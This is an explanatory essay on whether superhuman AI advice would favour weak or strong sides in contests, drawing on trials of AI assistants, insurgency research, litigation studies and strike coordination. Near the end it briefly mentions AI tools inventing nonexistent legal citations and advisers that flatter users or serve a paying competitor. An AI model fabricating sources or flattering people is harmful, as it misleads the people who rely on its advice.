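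The basic test is therefore to relieve a shortage and see whether results change. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe three other signs that a shortage is binding: people pay a high price for the scarce resource, they go to some trouble to do without it, and businesses that need little of it do better than businesses that need a lot. They also stress that a shortage is binding only if it is worse than the shortages of the things used with that resource. A country with badly educated workers may gain little from better schools if its factories lack reliable electricity.

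The same applies to a movement with bad strategists. In California's grape fields, the AFL-CIO's committee had more money than Chavez's association but achieved less, so money probably wasn't what the committee lacked most. That fits the constraint argument. The case of Gene Sharp's handbook is less encouraging. Activists had free advice on strategy, yet nonviolent campaigns became less successful. Governments may have learned too, or the movements may have needed something a handbook couldn't provide.

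Relieving one shortage can even do harm while others remain. In one of Hausmann and colleagues' examples, tariffs protect both a finished product and the parts that go into it. The tariff on the finished product has already drawn too many resources into making it, and cutting the tariff on parts draws in more. If this harm outweighs the usual gain from cutting a tariff, the country ends up poorer. Similarly, a plan for a general strike might suit a disciplined union but ruin one whose members drift back to work after three days and then lose their jobs.

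### When the scarcest input sets the result

Suppose a side can achieve only as much as its scarcest input allows. On a made-up scale, an underdog has 3 points of strategy, 6 of organisation and 8 of funds, so it achieves 3. The strong actor has 5, 9 and 10, so it achieves 5. Both then get an adviser that raises their strategy to 10. Organisation is now the scarcest input for both, so the underdog achieves 6 and the strong actor achieves 9.

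The underdog has gone from 60% of its opponent's strength to 67%, but the gap between them has widened from 2 points to 3. This change helps the underdog only if the outcome depends on the ratio of their strengths rather than the difference.

| Case | Underdog before and after | Strong actor before and after | Underdog's strength as a share of its opponent's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both take the advice | 3 → 6 | 5 → 9 | 60% → 67% |
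| The underdog's organisation is only 3 | 3 → 3 | 5 → 9 | 60% → 33% |
| The strong actor's strategy was already 9 | 3 → 6 | 9 → 9 | 33% → 67% |
| The strong actor ignores the advice | 3 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 60% → 120% |

If the underdog's organisation is as weak as its strategy, it gains nothing from the advice. It may know which port to close but be unable to close it. The strong actor still improves, so the underdog's strength falls to a third of its opponent's.

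The example exaggerates how strictly a side's resources limit its results. Part of strategy is choosing plans that need little of what a side lacks. An adviser could tell a badly organised movement to abandon the month-long strike and instead ask shoppers to boycott one brand, which they can do without meeting. So good advice would usually help even a weak organisation, though less than it would help one with more plans to choose from.

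The constraint argument works only if typical challengers are poor strategists, strong actors have little left to gain from advice, and challengers can carry out the advice they get.

The second of these, usually stated as "strong actors already buy good advice", is true by human standards. Strong actors do spend much more on advice, but the adviser in question is better than any human. On a scale that includes such an adviser, a ministry with excellent planners might rate 5 out of 10, which leaves it plenty to gain. The ministry would start at 9, as in the third row of the table, only if superhuman strategy were just slightly better than what governments can already buy.

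The Vietnam War suggests a different reason why a strong actor might not improve. Washington had a correct analysis of the war of attrition but kept fighting it anyway. A government like that stays at 5 whoever advises it, and in the fourth row the underdog overtakes it. The constraint argument therefore applies best to opponents who can't change, whether or not they were already well advised.

### Challengers who left no record

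People write books about the underdogs who won. Lists of wars are less selective, but they still leave out rebellions that end too quickly or kill too few people.

In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, and identified sixteen. Four, including the Lord's Resistance Army, became a serious threat to the government. The other twelve couldn't hold a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before government forces destroyed them or drove them over the border. Only one of the sixteen appears after 1986 in the Correlates of War dataset, the main source for Arreguín-Toft's count of unequal wars. Seven appear in a more detailed dataset, which includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year.

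This is *survivor bias*. If the early failures are missing, the underdogs who remain look stronger and perhaps cleverer than underdogs in general. If three other challengers had failed early for every war on Arreguín-Toft's list, as in Uganda, counting them would lower the weak side's win rate from 28.5% to about 7%. The true ratio is unknown, and wars between states are much harder to overlook than a rebellion by a few dozen men in a forest. But the typical person who starts a rebellion probably does far worse than the published figures suggest.

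Those people may not have failed for lack of good strategy. Lewis gives a different explanation. A new rebel group is usually small and poorly armed, so even a weak state can destroy it after learning who its members are and where they sleep. Nearby villagers often know both, and if just a few of them tell the authorities, the group may not survive.

Villagers decide whether to inform on rebels partly by judging whether the rebels are likely to win and deserve to. At this stage they have little except rumours to go on, and they trust those they hear from relatives. Lewis argues that family networks in ethnically homogeneous areas spread rumours in the rebels' favour more effectively, so fewer people inform. In the chapter *Civilians* (Lewis, 2020), she reports that only the groups that formed in such areas became viable. The sample is small, with sixteen groups in one country, and the areas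 differ in other ways too, but she also compares two pairs of groups in detail to see how the process worked.

Advising the twelve to start somewhere else might not have helped. Rebels usually begin near home or where they have other strong connections, for good reason, and a man from a mixed district might have done even worse among strangers in a homogeneous one. Many of the groups already knew some of what an adviser would suggest, such as winning small, easy fights first so that people would talk about them. For some of them the best advice was probably not to start at all, which could have saved many lives but wouldn't have made the weak win more often.

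The government would also have an adviser. Lewis thinks states prevent rebellions largely by getting information from the countryside, and a good adviser could help an interior ministry decide where to recruit informers and which reports to believe. If lack of secrecy is new rebels' biggest problem, equal advice might make it worse.

The Ugandan case supports the claim that typical challengers are unlike the famous ones, but it gives little reason to think that strategy is what they lack most. The rarity of opposite-approach wars is just as ambiguous. Armed rebels are also an extreme case. A tenants' group or a small political party can operate openly and survive several mistakes, so it may have more use for advice.

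### What happened when weak performers got AI advice

Trials of AI assistants can test the last premise, that people who do badly can act on good advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes the most relevant one, a 2023 trial by Otis, Clarke and colleagues with 640 people in Kenya who ran small businesses such as farms, food stalls and clothes shops. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 got a standard business guide.

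The assistant tailored its advice to small Kenyan businesses, so it wouldn't tell a poultry farmer to look for venture capital. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, along with the benefits of each and some instructions. Over roughly the next two and a half months, the researchers asked all the participants about their revenue and profits.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses were performing below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the gain is weaker, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the assistant had no effect on the stronger group. There is better evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently.

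The weaker owners asked similar questions to the stronger ones and got similar advice, so the difference in results seems to have come from how they used it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their own business. Otis and colleagues' 2024 draft gave a different explanation, that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems, but the published version drops it. The current explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference in results.

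This result counts against the constraint argument, because the advice hurt the owners who seemed to need it most. But the trial sorted people by revenue and profit, which reflect capital and luck as well as judgement. An owner with little cash may have cut prices because that was the only suggestion she could afford to try. The two groups also weren't competing with each other, so "weak" here means less successful rather than an underdog in a contest.

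Other trials have found the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. They report that agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Novices and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations which replies worked, so in effect it passed the best agents' habits on to the rest.

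A novice could often send the suggested reply unchanged, but a Kenyan shopkeeper couldn't use a suggestion to find new customers so directly. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, thinks this difference explains why some trials narrow the gap between strong and weak performers and others widen it. He tested the idea in a debating competition with 142 Spanish university students in spring 2023. After a first round without AI, he gave half of them 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and let them use it to prepare for the remaining rounds, but not during the debates. Three judges unaware of the experiment scored each recording.

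On average, ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on students' scores. Among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT later scored 5.2% higher than those without it. ChatGPT did not raise scores in the bottom half. The stronger students improved on four of the judges' five criteria, including rebuttal. The weaker students improved mainly in clarity, perhaps because borrowing a structure from ChatGPT was easier for them than telling a good argument from a bad one.

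The debates were a real contest, and in some of them both sides had ChatGPT. If the scores carry over to those debates, giving both debaters the tool would have favoured the stronger one. But a single first-round score is a rough measure of ability, and few of the students had much experience with ChatGPT, which was four months old.

A movement's work includes tasks of both kinds. Volunteers can use an AI-written leaflet, permit application or translation with little change, so a less skilled movement should catch up with a more skilled one on these tasks. But organizers can't carry out a walkout just by copying what an AI wrote. Strategy consists mostly of decisions of this second kind, which counts against the constraint argument.

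### Does a better adviser remove the problem?

All three assistants are now obsolete. The one at the software company dates from 2020 and 2021, and the other two trials used models from early 2023. Newer trials suggest that AI can change more than these trials showed, though they don't settle who gains most from strategic advice. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 Procter & Gamble employees develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those from pairs without it. Without AI, technical and commercial staff each tended to propose solutions from their own specialty, but with it both groups' proposals were more balanced. The trial didn't test whether anyone could carry out a proposal.

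Judgement mattered for the Kenyan owners because the suggestions they received were so mixed, and a superhuman adviser should help a good deal with that problem. Suppose an assistant gives a shopkeeper five suggestions, two that would raise her profit by 10% and three that would cut it by 5%. If she picks one at random, she can expect to gain 1%. If she can recognise a good one, she gains 10%, and if she is drawn to whatever sounds familiar, she loses 5%. With an adviser good enough to offer only the first two, any shopkeeper would gain 10%, however she chose between them.

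The adviser could also ask more questions before it answered. It might find out that the shopkeeper has no savings and owes money to a supplier, and then drop the plan that requires buying stock in bulk. It could check a week later whether she had followed its advice, and adjust the plan if she hadn't.

A weak actor would still have to decide which adviser to believe. Someone who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one may also struggle to tell the best adviser from one that flatters her or one that a competitor has paid for. A public record of advisers' results would help in business, where advice soon affects sales. Movements get fewer chances to check. If an adviser recommends accepting a small concession and waiting two years, members who hate the idea can find plenty of people to call it a betrayal, and nobody can prove them wrong before the movement has to decide.

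Better advice also can't settle what a group wants. Some dockers might accept a one-in-five risk of losing their jobs for a 10% raise, and others wouldn't. An adviser can work out the best plan for either group, but the dockers have to agree on how much risk to take before it can recommend a single plan for the port.

The Kenyan result therefore shouldn't be applied directly to superhuman advice. Choosing well among suggestions would matter much less, but trust, agreement and the means to act would matter about as much as they do now. The trials provide no evidence that weak actors have more of these than strong ones.

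### Equal lawyers, unequal parties

Court cases can test the constraint argument because a judge applies the same rules to both sides, and each side gets most of its strategy from a professional. If the weaker party mainly lacked advice, equally good lawyers should make the two sides nearly equal.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) gives reasons to doubt that weak actors gain most from advice. It distinguishes *one-shotters*, who rarely go to court, from *repeat players*, who go often. Someone injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The company's position gives it advantages that would remain even if both sides had equally good lawyers. It wrote the policy with earlier disputes in mind. It knows the court's staff and habits. Its reputation for fighting or settling affects how the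 next claimant bargains.

The company can also spread its risk over many cases. Suppose the injured driver has a 50% chance of winning $10,000. On average the claim is worth $5,000, but she has rent to pay and can't risk getting nothing, so she accepts $3,000. The result of any one case matters little to the company. If it settles a hundred like this, it saves about $200,000 compared with what it would expect to pay at trial, before counting legal costs. A superhuman adviser could tell the driver precisely what her claim is worth and still be right to recommend the $3,000.

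Repeat players can even shape the law. If a case seems likely to create a precedent that would cost the company millions, it can offer that claimant a generous settlement and take a more favourable case to judgment. Again, her adviser should tell her to take the money. Claimants as a group can then end up with worse rules, even though each of them received excellent advice.

Galanter called his essay speculative, and the measured advantage isn't always large. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues looked at a century of decisions by American state supreme courts in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987) and found that stronger parties did better fairly consistently, but by a small margin. However, a sample of appeals leaves out people who settled cheaply or never sued.

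Experiments with eviction cases come closer to separating the effect of advice from that of other kinds of help. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy report one in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013). Tenants in a Massachusetts court got instruction and help with their paperwork, and a randomly chosen group was also offered a lawyer to handle the whole case. About two thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one third of the rest. This suggests that instruction helped tenants much less than full representation did. But a sister experiment in a different Massachusetts court found no clear difference between the two kinds of help, so the result may depend on the judge, the lawyers or which tenants the lawyers choose to help.

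AI can draft a legal motion as well as explain what one is, which blurs the line between advising and doing. People without lawyers are already using it. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a Californian tenant, lost her eviction trial, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI tool, to keep fighting the eviction, and won. But AI can also invent material, such as citations of cases that don't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It has many hundreds of entries, and people representing themselves account for a large share.

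Neither kind of evidence gives a success rate. White's case made the news because she won, and Charlotin's list contains only filings in which somebody noticed a problem. Present models also invent citations, which a superhuman adviser shouldn't do.

The constraint argument looks better in cases where the weaker side currently does nothing. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that American courts had decided more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits by default in the places with data, generally because the person sued never responded. Some of those people owed the money and had no defence. Others may not have understood the papers, or may have been sued for the wrong amount. An adviser that explained the summons and drafted a reply could change the outcome of their cases at almost no cost. Suing a thousand people for $1,500 each would also be much less attractive to a collector if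 several hundred of them used such advice to make it prove its case.

Collectors could use the same technology to file more lawsuits and prepare better evidence, but they already had lawyers and standard forms, so they should gain less. This is about as close as a real case comes to the third row of the table, where the strong actor has little left to learn. It depends on the underdog needing only to show up with a competent answer. If the other side is willing to spend heavily on a single case, the advantages Galanter described return.

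### If AI also helps people organise

Galanter's remedy was to turn one-shotters into repeat players. Tenants who form a union can keep records of what a landlord has done, share the cost of a risky case and refuse a settlement that helps one of them at the expense of the rest. In the worked example's terms, tenants need more organisation as well as more strategy.

AI could supply some of the underdog's organisation. A union's volunteers spend much of their time on membership lists, rotas, minutes, translation and reminding people about meetings. An AI system could do most of this and train new representatives in the evenings. If this raised the underdog's organisation from 6 to 8, its strength would also rise from 6 to 8, and it would need more money to go further. Even if the strong actor's organisation rose from 9 to 10, the underdog would have 80% of its opponent's strength, compared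 with 60% before either had any help.

Coordination can make a much bigger difference than you would expect from these numbers, because people often hold back only until others join. Suppose a port has 1,000 dockers. A hundred will strike whatever happens, 300 will strike if at least 500 people do, 500 will strike if at least 700 do, and 100 never will. If nobody knows what the others would do, the first hundred walk out alone. If an AI system collects everyone's conditions in confidence, it can find that 900 people would strike together and call them out on the same morning, without anyone changing their conditions.

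The port's owners can make the same calculation. If they buy off 201 of the 900, only 699 remain, which is too few for the group that wanted 700. Once that group drops out, the 300 also have too few people striking with them, and the strike shrinks to those who would have walked out anyway. With an adviser that could estimate the dockers' conditions, the owners could work out how many raises to offer and avoid the cost of offering one to everybody. So both sides gain from understanding how people influence one another, and the result depends on who has better information about the dockers and how much the owners can spend.

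*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, provides some evidence that AI can help groups agree. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on political questions. An AI system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, so the result may not extend to actions such as strikes, in which workers give up wages.

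Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI to both help and hinder ordinary people. Cheap forecasting and automated searches of public information could help them understand events much better. But AI-made content could also split them into audiences that rarely hear the same news, which would make it harder for them to act together. Forethought argues that these effects could happen but doesn't measure them.

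The help would be riskiest for groups that depend on secrecy. Organising the strike requires telling the system who would join and on what conditions. If the police obtained the dockers' answers, they would have all 900 names and would know how many people they needed to frighten to stop the strike.
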